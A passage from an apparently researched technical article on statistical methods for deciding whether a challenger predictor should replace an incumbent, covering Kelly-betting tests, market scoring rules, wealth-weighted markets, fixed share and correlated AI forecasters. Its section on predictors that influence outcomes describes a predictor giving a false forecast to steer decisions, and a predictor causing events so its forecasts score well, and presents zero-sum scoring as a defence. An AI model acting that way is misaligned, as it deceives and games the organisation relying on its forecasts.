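if the event happens, and by the matching expression if it doesn't. This is what a full Kelly bettor would get if its forecast were the average of the two predictors' forecasts. In the running example, the half-stake challenger makes money in the long run if the true frequency is above about 62.5%, and the half-stake incumbent does if it is below about 67.5%. Between those values, each can grow rich at the other's prices.

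The effect is larger when each predictor has information the other lacks. Suppose two types of question are equally common, and the event happens 90% of the time on both. Predictor A forecasts 90% on the first type and 50% on the second. Predictor B does the reverse. Both predictors have an expected Brier score of 0.17 and an expected log score of −0.509. The table shows how A's wealth changes when it bets at B's prices.

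| | Type 1 (A 90%, B 50%) | Type 2 (A 50%, B 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full stakes, event happens | × 1.80 | × 0.56 |
| Full stakes, event does not happen | × 0.20 | × 5.00 |
| Full stakes, average growth | +0.368 nats | −0.368 nats |
| Half stakes, event happens | × 1.40 | × 0.78 |
| Half stakes, event does not happen | × 0.60 | × 3.00 |
| Half stakes, average growth | +0.252 nats | −0.116 nats |

At full stakes, A's gains on the first type cancel its losses on the second. At half stakes, the losses shrink by more than the gains, and A gains an average of 0.068 nats a question. By symmetry, B gains the same when it bets at A's prices. Each would turn $1 into $20 in about 44 questions.

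When each predictor can exploit the other, the organisation should combine them. Here the average of the two forecasts is 70% on every question, which has an expected log score of −0.441. That is 0.068 nats better than either predictor, which is also the rate at which the half-stake bettors profit. A and B have equal scores, so comparing them doesn't reveal this improvement. To find it from scores, an evaluator would have to think of scoring the average as a third candidate.

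Using A for the first type and B for the second would beat the average, giving 90% every time and a log score of −0.325. Mutual profit shows that combining two predictors can help, but not how best to combine them. One method is to let both trade in one market, where a predictor's influence grows with its wealth.

Moderate stakes also help when the organisation only wants to detect a better challenger. Henzi and Ziegel simulated pairs of forecasts in which the true probability was a mixture of the two. Bets sized as if the challenger's forecast were exactly right detected its advantage clearly less often than bets sized for a probability closer to the middle between the two forecasts.

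### Why two experts are easier to test than one

Economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which a forecaster may know nothing but try to pass as an expert. The classic test of a single forecaster is calibration, which requires rain on 30% of the days for which the forecaster gave a 30% chance. As Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) recount in *On comparison of expert*, Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass this test by choosing forecasts partly at random. In 2003, Sandroni extended the result to every test that a true expert is sure to pass.

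Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, trace the paradox to the fact that a lottery over probabilities is itself a probability. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain that day is 20% or 80%. For anyone who cannot see the coin, the chance of rain is 50%, so a forecaster that gives 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and a test of that forecaster alone has no grounds to fail it. An expert who sees the coin forecasts 20% or 80% accordingly. By betting at the first forecaster's price of 50 cents, the expert increases the logarithm of their wealth by about 0.19 nats a day on average, which turns 1 dollar into 20 dollars in about 16 days.

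Al-Najjar and Weinstein prove that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify that expert within a fixed time, to any desired precision. The test selects the expert whose forecasts gave the observed outcomes the higher probability. According to Kavaler and Smorodinsky, it can fail only if the uninformed expert's forecasts are close to the informed expert's, in which case a wrong choice does little harm.

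The tester can also act as the second expert. In Stewart's *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (2009), the tester starts with a prior over the possible processes, and a likelihood test separates informed from uninformed experts with high probability under that prior. The test rejects a true expert if the tester quickly learns the true probabilities from the data, because the expert cannot win much by betting against a tester who knows nearly as much.

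Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, check each forecaster's calibration using the other's forecasts as well. In their cross-calibration test, each forecaster gives a range of probabilities, such as 70% to 80%, and days are grouped by the combination of ranges the two gave. A forecaster passes only if, for every combination that keeps coming up, the long-run frequency of the event falls within that forecaster's range. In the coin example, the forecaster that always gives 50% passes ordinary calibration but fails this test, because it rains on 80% of the days when the other forecaster gives 80%.

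A true expert is certain to pass, whatever the others do, and false experts fail for all but a topologically small set of true processes. Feinberg and Stewart also consider a similar test for when no true expert is present. It can prevent several false experts from all passing at once, but it will fail some true experts.

### The case for the likelihood ratio

Kavaler and Smorodinsky asked which comparison test an evaluator should use, and answered by listing properties that such a test should have. In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), the test gives each of two experts a rank between 0 and 1, and the ranks add up to one. The paper proposes three axioms:

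- **Anonymity:** swapping the experts swaps their ranks.
- **Error-freeness:** an expert must consider it unlikely that the test will end up strongly favouring the other. If the test ranks the first expert below ε, the first expert's probability for that outcome may be at most ε/(1 − ε) times the second expert's.
- **Reasonableness:** if one expert gives some event a much higher probability than the other does, it must also consider it possible that the event happens and the test then favours it.

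One test that satisfies all three axioms gives the first expert the rank W/(1 + W), where W is its wealth from Kelly betting at the second expert's prices, so a wealth of 20 gives a rank of about 95%. Setting ε to 1/21 in the second axiom gives a factor of 1/20, the same bound as in Ville's inequality.

Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that any other anonymous and reasonable test violates error-freeness, unless both experts are certain that its rankings will converge to the same values as this test's. The theorem covers only the limits of the rankings, so it doesn't settle how much wealth a gate should require or when to decide.

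Each earlier test fails at least one axiom. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test favors whichever expert is ahead, however small the lead. Suppose the first expert gives an event 99% on the first day, the second gives it 100%, and they agree from then on. If the first expert is right, there is a 99% chance that the event happens and the test permanently favors the second expert, on a lead of 0.01 nats. Cross-calibration can ignore even a large lead. If one expert rules out something that happens on the first day, and the two agree on everything afterwards, both can still pass, because one day has no effect on a long-run frequency.

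A comparison of long-run average Brier scores also has that weakness. If an expert gives 0% to an event that happens, its likelihood ratio stays at zero forever, while its deficit in the average Brier score shrinks as more questions are scored. An organisation that would forgive one such mistake in ten thousand questions may not want the third axiom.

Even the likelihood ratio cannot always find the better expert. An ideal test would become certain of the informed expert whenever the two experts' probabilities differ at all, and Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that no such test exists. If one expert forecasts 60% on the first day, the other forecasts 70%, and they agree from then on, only the first day's outcome can help tell them apart. An ideal test exists for a restricted set of experts only if, for any two of them, there is a set of histories that one considers certain and the other impossible.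 Experts who each repeat a different constant probability forever, like the forecasters in the running example, meet this condition because each is certain of a different long-run frequency.

Only questions on which the two experts disagree help decide between them, so the speed of the test depends on how often they disagree. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that, for any required precision, there is a fixed number of substantial disagreements after which the informed expert is very likely to be ranked near the top, whatever the two forecasting methods are. Under the log score, an expert whose forecasts are exactly right gains an average of at least 0.02 nats on each question where the two forecasts differ by ten percentage points or more, so roughly 150 such questions are enough to reach a wealth of 20.

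### When neither predictor is right

Most of these theorems assume that one of the two experts knows the truth. Kavaler and Smorodinsky also give an example in which neither does. Rain is a fair coin flip, and one forecaster always says 60% while the other always says 10%. A comparison should favour the first, and the bet does so quickly. Betting at the prices set by the 10% forecaster, the 60% forecaster gains 0.49 nats a day on average, which turns 1 dollar into 20 in about six days. This doesn't show that 60% is a good forecast, since someone who forecast 50% could win money from the 60% forecaster too. Kavaler and Smorodinsky still consider the comparison useful, because an organisation that dismisses its only forecaster has to fall back on its own untested beliefs.

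The more serious difficulty is that Ville's inequality protects an incumbent only if its probabilities are right, or wrong in the direction that favours the incumbent. Suppose the true frequency in the running example is 64%. The incumbent's 60% is closer than the challenger's 70%, and it has better expected Brier and log scores. But a 60-cent ticket is now worth 64 cents, so the game is no longer fair. The challenger stakes too much and tends to lose, but in about half of all runs lucky streaks will take its wealth to 20 at some point, and a gate with no deadline would then adopt the worse predictor. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a wealth threshold of nearly 800,000.

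Henzi and Ziegel's tests avoid this by changing the price of the bet on the event. For every proper scoring rule, there is a price between the two forecasts at which the bet is fair exactly when the two expected scores are equal. That price is 65 cents for the Brier score and about 65.1 cents for the log score. A bettor who buys at that price has no expected profit as long as the incumbent's expected score is at least as good, so Ville's inequality holds even if both predictors are wrong.

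Henzi and Ziegel also derive the best bet against a stronger claim, that the incumbent is at least as good under every proper scoring rule at once. The price is then the incumbent's own forecast, and the wealth is the likelihood ratio. The table gives the time each bet needs in the running example, with a true frequency of 70% and the best possible stakes. (With slightly smaller stakes, the Brier bet needs the 540 days given earlier.)

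| Claim that the bet tests | Price | Growth per question | Questions to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent at least as good under every proper score | 60 cents | 0.0216 nats | about 139 |
| Incumbent at least as good on the Brier score | 65 cents | 0.0056 nats | about 532 |
| Incumbent at least as good on the log score | 65.1 cents | 0.0054 nats | about 556 |

The direct bet is four times as fast because it tests a weaker claim. A large wealth shows that the incumbent's probabilities were too low on some questions, but it doesn't guarantee that the challenger's are better. An organisation that wants at most a 5% chance of adopting a challenger with a worse log score needs the slower bet, even though the direct bet's wealth is calculated from the difference in log scores.

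### Better sometimes, or better on average

When forecasts vary from day to day, the organisation also has to decide what "the incumbent is at least as good" means over time. In Henzi and Ziegel's test, the null hypothesis (the claim the test tries to refute) is that the incumbent is at least as good on every occasion, given what was known when the forecasts were made. Refuting it shows only that the challenger was better on some occasions. Henzi and Ziegel call this a minimal requirement and recommend the test for comparing a new method with an established one.

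Henzi and Ziegel applied it to ten years of rain forecasts for the airports of Brussels, Frankfurt, London and Zurich. The forecasts come from different statistical methods that all correct the same weather simulations. One method is general-purpose. Another is designed for rainfall, and they also ran a reduced version of it that ignores how widely the simulations disagree. They fitted each method on half the data and compared the Brier scores on the other half. The table shows four of the 60 comparisons, along with the p-value from a conventional test, where a small value counts as evidence that the first method is better.

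| Comparison | Brier scores | Wealth | Conventional p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1 day ahead: general vs reduced | 0.109 vs 0.114 | 160 billion | 0.021 |
| Brussels, 1 day ahead: full vs reduced | 0.117 vs 0.118 | 130 | 0.070 |
| Zurich, 3 days ahead: general vs reduced | 0.121 vs 0.121 | 32 | 0.44 |
| Brussels, 5 days ahead: full vs general | 0.161 vs 0.171 | 17 | 0.0002 |

In the Zurich comparison, the two methods' average scores are equal to three decimal places, yet the bettor's wealth passes 20. A score threshold would not detect a difference, and the conventional test doesn't either. The bet makes money because a method can be better on particular days without being better overall.

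The Brussels forecasts for five days ahead show a drawback of betting. A bettor can reinvest its winnings only after learning the outcome, and by then four more forecasts are out. Henzi and Ziegel therefore run five separate accounts, each betting on every fifth day, and average them. None of the accounts can build on the others' gains, so their average wealth stays below 20 even though the conventional test gives very strong evidence. This would be a much bigger problem for an organisation that forecasts events a year ahead.

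Choe and Ramdas argue that when two forecasters are unrelated, hardly anyone believes that one is at least as good as the other on every occasion, so rejecting that hypothesis means little. In their example, the first forecaster is slightly better than the second every Sunday and much worse on the other six days. A powerful test of Henzi and Ziegel's hypothesis will eventually reject the claim that the second forecaster is always at least as good. An organisation that switched to the first forecaster because of this result would end up with the worse one.

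Choe and Ramdas instead test whether the challenger is no better on average up to any point in time. In its basic form, the evidence is

E = exp(λ · total score lead − ψ(λ) · V)

where λ plays the part of the stake, V measures how much the score differences have varied, and ψ(λ) sets the charge for that variation. In Henzi and Ziegel's test, the stake can change from day to day, so a bettor that noticed the pattern could bet only on Sundays. Here λ stays the same throughout, and the weekday losses count in full. Choe and Ramdas average E over many values of λ to avoid having to choose one.

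Fewer differences met this stricter standard on the same rain data. For forecasts one day ahead, the general method was better than both versions of the rainfall model in Brussels, and the full rainfall model was better than the reduced one in Frankfurt and Zurich. In the Frankfurt comparison that had produced a wealth of 160 billion, wealth did not reach 20 under the new test. There is overwhelming evidence that the general method was sometimes better in Frankfurt, but not enough evidence that it was better on average.

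Choe and Ramdas also compared FiveThirtyEight with the betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. The evidence that the odds had the better average Brier score reached 2,979. They estimated the lead at about 0.0016, with a 95% interval of 0.0006 to 0.0027 that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. For comparison, the odds beat a constant forecast of 50% by only about 0.009. A score gate that required a Brier improvement of 0.01 would therefore have rejected the odds as a replacement for either FiveThirtyEight or the constant forecast.

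## Letting both predictors trade in one market

An organisation can let the incumbent and the challenger trade in one market and use the price as its forecast, instead of choosing between them. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule pays each trader for improving the forecast, which with two predictors amounts to comparing their scores. In a market of Kelly bettors, each trader's influence on the price is proportional to its wealth, so the better predictor gradually gains influence as it wins money from the worse one.

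### Paying for each change to the forecast

Ordinary betting markets need at least two people who want to bet on the same event at the same time, so a market with few traders may have no trades. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, solves this with "sequentially shared scoring rules". The market always displays a forecast, and anyone may replace it with another. Once the outcome is known, the trader receives the new forecast's score minus the score of the forecast it replaced. The difference can be negative, so the trader must deposit the most it could lose before trading.

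With the log score, a trader who changes the probability of the actual outcome from p to q receives b · ln(q/p), where b is a dollar amount chosen by the market's sponsor. Suppose b is $100 and the challenger changes the incumbent's 60% to 70%. It gains $15.42 if the event happens and loses $28.77 if it doesn't. If such events happen 70% of the time, it gains an average of $2.16, which is $100 times its expected lead of 0.0216 nats. Its total profit across all questions is $100 times its total lead on the log score, and that lead is also the logarithm of its wealth in a direct Kelly bet. So a gate that requires a $300 profit in this market is almost the same as one that requires a wealth of 20 in the direct bet. If the sponsor used the Brier score, the profit would be a difference in Brier scores instead.

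The same trade can be described as buying tickets from a market maker that raises its price as the challenger buys. To move the price from 60 to 70 cents, the challenger buys 44.2 tickets for $28.77, an average of 65.1 cents each. That average is the break-even price from Henzi and Ziegel's test of the log score, so the challenger makes money in the long run only if its expected log score is better than the incumbent's.

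Each trader in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor's cost depends only on the first and last forecasts. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (Chen and Vaughan, 2010) gives the sponsor's maximum loss as b · ln N when the market opens with equal probabilities for N outcomes, which is about $69 for a yes-or-no question here. An organisation can instead open the market at the incumbent's forecast, so that it pays only when the last forecast scores better than the incumbent's.

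This design combines the two predictors' knowledge only if they learn from each other's trades. If the incumbent keeps moving the price to 60% and the challenger keeps moving it back to 70%, the final price depends only on who trades last. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, expects rational traders to revise their beliefs until they agree, though he notes that people converge less in conversation than the theory predicts.

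Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested whether language models can do this. Three traders each received a piece of private information, and the three pieces together settled a yes-or-no question. They then traded under the log version of Hanson's rule. In the two easiest settings, the median market probability of the correct answer was nearly 100%. It fell to 73% in a harder setting and 50% in the hardest, where a trader has to work out what the others know about one another's knowledge. More capable models, released by April 2026, did better in all but the hardest setting. In that setting, they more often left the price near 50% and were less often confidently wrong.

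### Influence in proportion to wealth

In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyse a market without a sponsor. The traders bet only with each other, so their combined wealth stays constant at, say, one dollar. Trader k starts with a share wₖ of it and forecasts that the event has probability rₖ. As in the direct bet, a Kelly bettor spends the fraction rₖ of its money on tickets for the event and the rest on tickets against it, whatever the price.

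The traders therefore spend a total of Σₖ wₖrₖ dollars on tickets for the event. One ticket of each kind together always pay one dollar, so the traders' combined dollar buys exactly one of each. The price of a ticket on the event is

P = Σₖ wₖrₖ

The price P is the average forecast, weighted by wealth. If the event happens, trader k's new wealth is wₖrₖ/P, the fraction of the winning ticket it owns. If the event doesn't happen, its new wealth is wₖ(1 − rₖ)/(1 − P). Both formulas are Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of the probability that trader k has the right forecasts.

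Suppose the incumbent starts with 99 cents and the challenger with one cent. The first price is 60.1%. The challenger's share rises to 1.16% if the event happens and falls to 0.75% if it doesn't. Over many questions, these small transfers add up. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed random forecasts, betting repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 50%. The price closely followed the observed frequency, only because money moved to the traders whose forecasts were closer to that frequency.

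### How much the market can lose

A forecaster's loss is its log score with the sign reversed. Let L be the market price's total loss and Lₖ the total loss of trader k. Each question multiplies the trader's wealth by the probability it gave to the outcome, divided by the probability the market gave. After any number of questions, the trader's wealth is

wₖ · e^(L − Lₖ)

No trader can own more than the one dollar that exists, so this is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives ln wₖ + L − Lₖ ≤ 0, or

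L ≤ Lₖ + ln(1/wₖ)

The market therefore never falls behind any trader by more than the logarithm of one over that trader's starting share. This bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary, whereas Ville's inequality requires the incumbent's probabilities to be right.

An organisation can use the market as a gate by giving the challenger 1% of the wealth. Over the whole record, however long it gets, the market then never does more than ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, worse than the incumbent, or more than ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, worse than the challenger. Trying out a worthless challenger therefore worsens the market's total score by less than half of what the challenger in the running example is expected to gain on one question.

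The challenger holds half the wealth once its likelihood ratio reaches 99, a lead of 4.6 nats. At 0.0216 nats a question, this takes about 213 questions. The table shows its progress if the lead grows steadily at that average rate.

| Questions | Challenger's share of wealth | Market price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60.1% |
| 50 | 3% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 8% | 60.8% |
| 139 | 17% | 61.7% |
| 213 | 50% | 65.0% |
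| 300 | 87% | 68.7% |
| 400 | 98% | 69.8% |

The lead varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 nats after 213 questions. A challenger one standard deviation below average would hold 5% of the wealth, and one standard deviation above average would hold 95%.

### Gradual transfer and one-time replacement

In the running example, a gate that switches once the challenger's wealth in a direct bet reaches 20 would switch after about 139 questions. At that point, the challenger in the table holds only 17%. A market that started the challenger with 5% would be about as fast, with the two predictors level after 136 questions. That market would never be more than 3.0 nats behind the challenger, and the gate could fall only slightly further behind.

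The difference appears when the challenger is worse than the incumbent. At a true frequency of 64%, the gate wrongly adopts the challenger in about half of all runs. After the switch, the organisation loses an average of 4.9 nats per 1,000 questions, and the total loss has no limit. The market that gives the challenger 5% never falls more than 0.05 nats behind the incumbent. A lucky streak increases the challenger's share, but it also puts the market ahead of the incumbent, and the market has to lose that lead before it can fall behind.

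Allowing the organisation to switch back doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen and Vaughan describe a rule that always follows whichever of two experts has the lower total loss. In their example, the expert in front loses one point in every round and the other loses nothing, so the lead keeps changing. After 100 rounds, the rule has lost 100 points and each expert only about 50. A score gate with no margin would do the same if it ran after every question. Rules that shift weight gradually between experts avoid this because each result moves only a little weight. Chen and Vaughan prove that market scoring rules belong to this family, although the proof treats trades as the data, rather than experts' scores.

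Some organisations need a single predictor, for example because a regulator has to approve a fixed version. They can switch to the challenger once it holds a chosen share of the wealth, but the guarantee against falling behind the incumbent ends when they switch.

### What combining predictors can add

A full-Kelly market can never beat its best trader over the whole record, because its total score lies between that trader's score and the limit set by the bound. Its price averages the forecasts, but as one trader pulls ahead, the average approaches that trader's forecast. This is a drawback when the predictors know different things, as the two specialists with equal scores do in the half-stake example. At full stakes, their relative wealth drifts at random, and one of them can hold almost all the money for a long time.

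Smaller stakes keep both predictors in the market. A trader that bets a fraction λ of the Kelly amount behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose forecast is λrₖ + (1 − λ)P, a mix of its own forecast rₖ and the market's forecast P. At half stakes, either of the two specialists makes money when the other sets the prices. One that had lost nearly everything would therefore tend to recover, and the price would stay close to their average forecast. The guarantee is weaker, because the allowance ln(1/wₖ) must be divided by λ. With half stakes and a 1% share for the challenger, the market can fall at most 0.02 nats behind the incumbent and 9.2 nats behind the challenger.

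The Brier score of an average forecast equals the members' average score minus the average squared distance between their forecasts and the mean forecast. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard result. For the two specialists, the formula gives 0.17 − 0.04 = 0.13, a clear improvement. In the running example, it gives 0.215 − 0.0025 = 0.2125, which beats the incumbent's 0.220 but not the challenger's 0.210. Averaging is therefore useful when neither predictor is simply a better version of the other.

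Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts per question from a pool of five AI models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team took two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 had only the third-best score on its own, so it would never have replaced the leader under a score threshold. But removing it lowered the team's score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1, because each could substitute for the other. The study used the same 113 questions to choose the team and to score it, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

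A predictor can also improve a better one's forecasts when the two are combined. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that scored slightly worse than the market consensus on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. A combination of the two beat the consensus alone. A score threshold would have rejected the system and lost that improvement.

### Traders that make the same mistakes

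Combining predictors helps less when their errors are alike, and language models often make similar errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 questions with known outcomes. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. This figure exaggerates the problem, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both models. In the running example, the two predictors' errors are perfectly correlated, yet the market still moves money to the better one. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a shared mistake.

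In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily stock recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek between February and November 2026. When all three rated the same stock in a calm market, they all recommended buying it 97% of the time. Zhang estimates that the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, and that their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for three independent voters of the same quality. The study covers only 24 stocks and one large sell-off.

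Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested traders of this kind in a market that used the log version of Hanson's rule. Ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation ρ of 0.70. The usual formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth is

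N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

which gives about 1.4 for the ten copies. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Using 40 copies didn't help. Between models from different families, the correlation was only 0.40, which would make ten of them worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference optimisation, the stage of training that teaches a model which answers people prefer.

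Giving every model the same weight can be less accurate than using only the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but when models were wrong, they tended to give the same wrong answer.

This objection doesn't affect the Kelly market's guarantee, which doesn't require independence. A market of fifteen traders who start with equal wealth would end at most ln 15, or 2.7 nats, behind the best of them, even if the other fourteen were copies of one another. The organisation should still set starting shares by type of model, since ten copies of the incumbent with equal shares have ten times the influence of one.

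However, if every trader makes the same mistake, the price contains it too, and no transfer of wealth can correct it. One remedy is to add a different kind of trader that takes little compute, such as a rule that uses the past frequency of similar events as its forecast. If this trader starts with 1% of the wealth, it can increase the market's total log loss by at most about 0.01 nats.

Similar traders can still produce good prices if they are well informed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which prices moved closer to an asset's true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. But random traders are easy to beat, and an organisation would instead compare the market with its existing predictor.

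### One extreme mistake

A Kelly bettor that gives 0% to an event that then happens loses everything and can never trade again. The market can continue if another trader gave the event some chance. If the incumbent made this mistake and the challenger didn't, the market's score would still be at most 4.6 nats behind the challenger's, but the incumbent would have no influence afterward, however good its other forecasts were. Hanson's rule with the log score forbids forecasts of 0% because the required deposit would be infinite.

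The usual protection is a limit on how extreme forecasts can be. If the market price is 60%, the challenger forecasts 0.1%, and the event happens, the challenger's wealth falls to 1/600 of what it was. At its average rate of gain in the running example, it would need about 300 questions to recover. Aitchison and colleagues applied a lower limit of 5% to their combined forecasts. With that limit, the same mistake would cut the challenger's wealth to 1/12, and recovery would take about 115 questions. But a 5% limit is unsuitable for rare disasters, because a predictor would have to give the same forecast for a risk of 1 in 1,000 as for a risk of 1 in 20.

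Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that a trader treat itself and the market as two experts and start with half its weight on each. The trader then loses at most half its money, however badly its own forecasts turn out, without having to limit them.

### Changing conditions

After one predictor has done better for a long time, the market can be slow to respond when the other becomes better. Suppose that after 1,000 questions in the running example, the true frequency falls from 70% to 60%, so that the incumbent is now exactly right. The challenger holds most of the wealth at that point, and the incumbent needs about 750 questions to regain half of it.

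The fixed share algorithm, which Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced in 1995, deals with this problem. In market terms, it is a small tax in which the organisation collects a fraction α of each trader's wealth after every question and divides the total equally among all traders. With two traders and a tax of 0.1%, neither can fall below 0.05% of the wealth. The incumbent would then need at most about 340 questions to draw level, even if the challenger had been ahead for decades.

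If conditions never change, the tax can add as much as 0.5 nats to the market's loss per 1,000 questions, so the market can now fall more than 0.01 nats behind the incumbent. Each change of leader can add as much as another 7.6 nats. As *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) notes, the algorithm is the ordinary Bayesian mixture when α is zero and a fixed average when α is one. The guarantee is best when α matches how often the best predictor changes, which an organisation rarely knows in advance.

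When conditions change, the benefit of fixed share can be large. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) compares statistical forecasts of hard-drive failures at Backblaze, a data storage company. The ordinary mixture, which works like the Kelly market, ended about 3 nats behind the best forecaster, which is consistent with the bound. With fixed share, the mixture beat the best single forecaster by about 400 nats on quarterly forecasts and 520 on yearly ones, for every tax rate of at least one divided by the number of rounds. These totals can't be compared with those for yes-or-no questions, because each round covers failures across a whole fleet of drives.

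### Predictors that influence the outcome

So far, the forecasts have had no effect on the events. If an organisation acts on a predictor's forecasts, the predictor may be able to improve its score by steering the organisation towards a more predictable outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm. One action succeeds 50% of the time and another 25%, and the organisation picks whichever has the higher forecast. A single honest predictor would lead it to the better action and get an expected log score of −0.693. If the predictor falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the organisation takes the worse one, and the predictor's honest 25% forecast for that action gets an expected score of −0.562.

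Hudson proposes a zero-sum score, in which each of two predictors receives its own score minus the other's. When the organisation takes the more predictable action, both predictors' own scores rise, so neither gains from it. The organisation must also act on the more favourable forecast for each action. If one predictor lies about the better action and the other is honest, the organisation ignores the lie and still takes the better action, and the liar loses 0.22 nats to its rival.

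Hudson proves that with a zero-sum score, if all predictors know the true probabilities, the organisation takes the best action in every equilibrium and all forecasts for that action are honest. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can achieve this. In a small simulation with eight actions, predictors trained on an ordinary score became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate overall. Predictors trained on the zero-sum score kept improving, as did the results of the decisions.

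A Kelly market is also zero-sum, unlike a sponsored market scoring rule. If a market using that scoring rule opened at 50% for both actions in the example, the traders together could expect no profit from the better action but 0.13 · b from the worse one.

The assumption that all predictors know the same things is a serious limitation here, because an organisation usually considers a challenger in the hope that it knows something the incumbent doesn't. A challenger that is better informed about one action can expect to gain on its rival only if the organisation takes that action, so it has a reason to promote the action even under zero-sum scoring. In one of Hudson's experiments, the benefits remained when the competing forecasts came from two randomly altered copies of the same model, but such copies differ far less than two separately built predictors might.

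Zero-sum scoring also doesn't stop a predictor from acting on the world directly. In the running example, a challenger that could make the event happen would gain 0.154 nats every time, about seven times its honest average. Hudson acknowledges that predictors with other ways to influence the world could make their own forecasts come true, and sees an advantage in purely predictive models because by default they can only predict. An organisation whose predictor can also take actions should exclude questions those actions could affect.

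### The cost of running every predictor

Combining forecasts takes little computation. According to *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010), the computing time for fixed share grows only in proportion to the number of predictors, once their forecasts are available. The main expense is producing the forecasts, especially if the incumbent is a team of people. Running a market with both predictors means continuing to pay for the incumbent's forecasts, an expense that a one-time replacement would end.

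The organisation can reduce the cost by letting the more expensive predictor skip questions. A trader that doesn't bet keeps its wealth, and the others set the price. The bound still holds, but for that trader it covers only the questions it traded on. If the incumbent forecasts one question in ten, chosen at random, the organisation pays a tenth of the cost of running it on every question. It can still notice when the incumbent becomes the better predictor again, though this takes about ten times as long.

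It can also stop running a predictor whose share has become very small. After 400 questions in the running example, the incumbent typically has less than 2% of the wealth and changes the price by less than 0.2 percentage points. Turning it off at that point barely changes the current forecast, but the market can no longer return to it if conditions later change in its favour.

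## When a better score yields a profit and when it does not

Full Kelly betting and Hanson's market both tie a trader's profit to a score, but the simplest betting gate doesn't. In that gate, the incumbent posts a price and the challenger buys as many tickets as it likes at that price. Prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket work similarly, because traders there accept offers that others have already posted. Gu and colleagues worked out when a better score leads to a profit in such a market. Their result also explains why a gate based only on who can make money sometimes picks the worse predictor.

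### A bet for each proper score

Suppose an event has several possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. For outcome k, the incumbent's probability and ticket price is pₖ, the challenger's forecast is qₖ and the true probability is fₖ. The challenger buys sₖ tickets on each outcome, where a negative number means a sale. If it can trade any amount at the posted prices, its expected profit is

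Σₖ sₖ · (fₖ − pₖ)

Gu and colleagues give a rule for choosing sₖ that depends on the score. Let G be the expected score of a forecaster whose forecast is exactly right, with higher scores being better. For every strictly proper score, G is a convex function of the forecast. The challenger's bet on each outcome is the slope of G at its own forecast minus the slope at the incumbent's:

s = ∇G(q) − ∇G(p)

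The table gives this bet for three scores. The spherical score is the probability the forecast gave to what happened, divided by the forecast's length ‖q‖ (the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities).

| Score | Tickets on outcome k | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Brier | 2(qₖ − pₖ) | Σₖ (qₖ − pₖ)² |
| Log | ln qₖ − ln pₖ | Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ) |
| Spherical | qₖ/‖q‖ − pₖ/‖p‖ | ‖p‖ − Σₖ pₖqₖ/‖q‖ |

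The last column gives the Bregman divergence, which measures how far apart the two forecasts are. It equals the expected amount by which the challenger would score worse than the incumbent if the incumbent's forecast were exactly right.

### Where the profit comes from

For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, the challenger buys 2(q − p) tickets. Its profit is 2(q − p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. Multiplying out gives

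2(q − p)(y − p) = [(p − y)² − (q − y)²] + (q − p)²

The term in square brackets is the challenger's lead on the Brier score, and the last term is the divergence. In the running example (forecasts of 60% and 70%, and a true frequency of 70%), the challenger buys 0.2 tickets and its expected profit is two cents. One cent comes from its Brier lead of 0.01 and the other from the divergence.

The same relation holds for every proper score. The expected score lead and the expected profit are both linear in the true probabilities, with the same slope, so they differ by a constant. If the incumbent were exactly right, the expected profit would be zero and the challenger's score would be behind by the divergence, so the constant must be the divergence.

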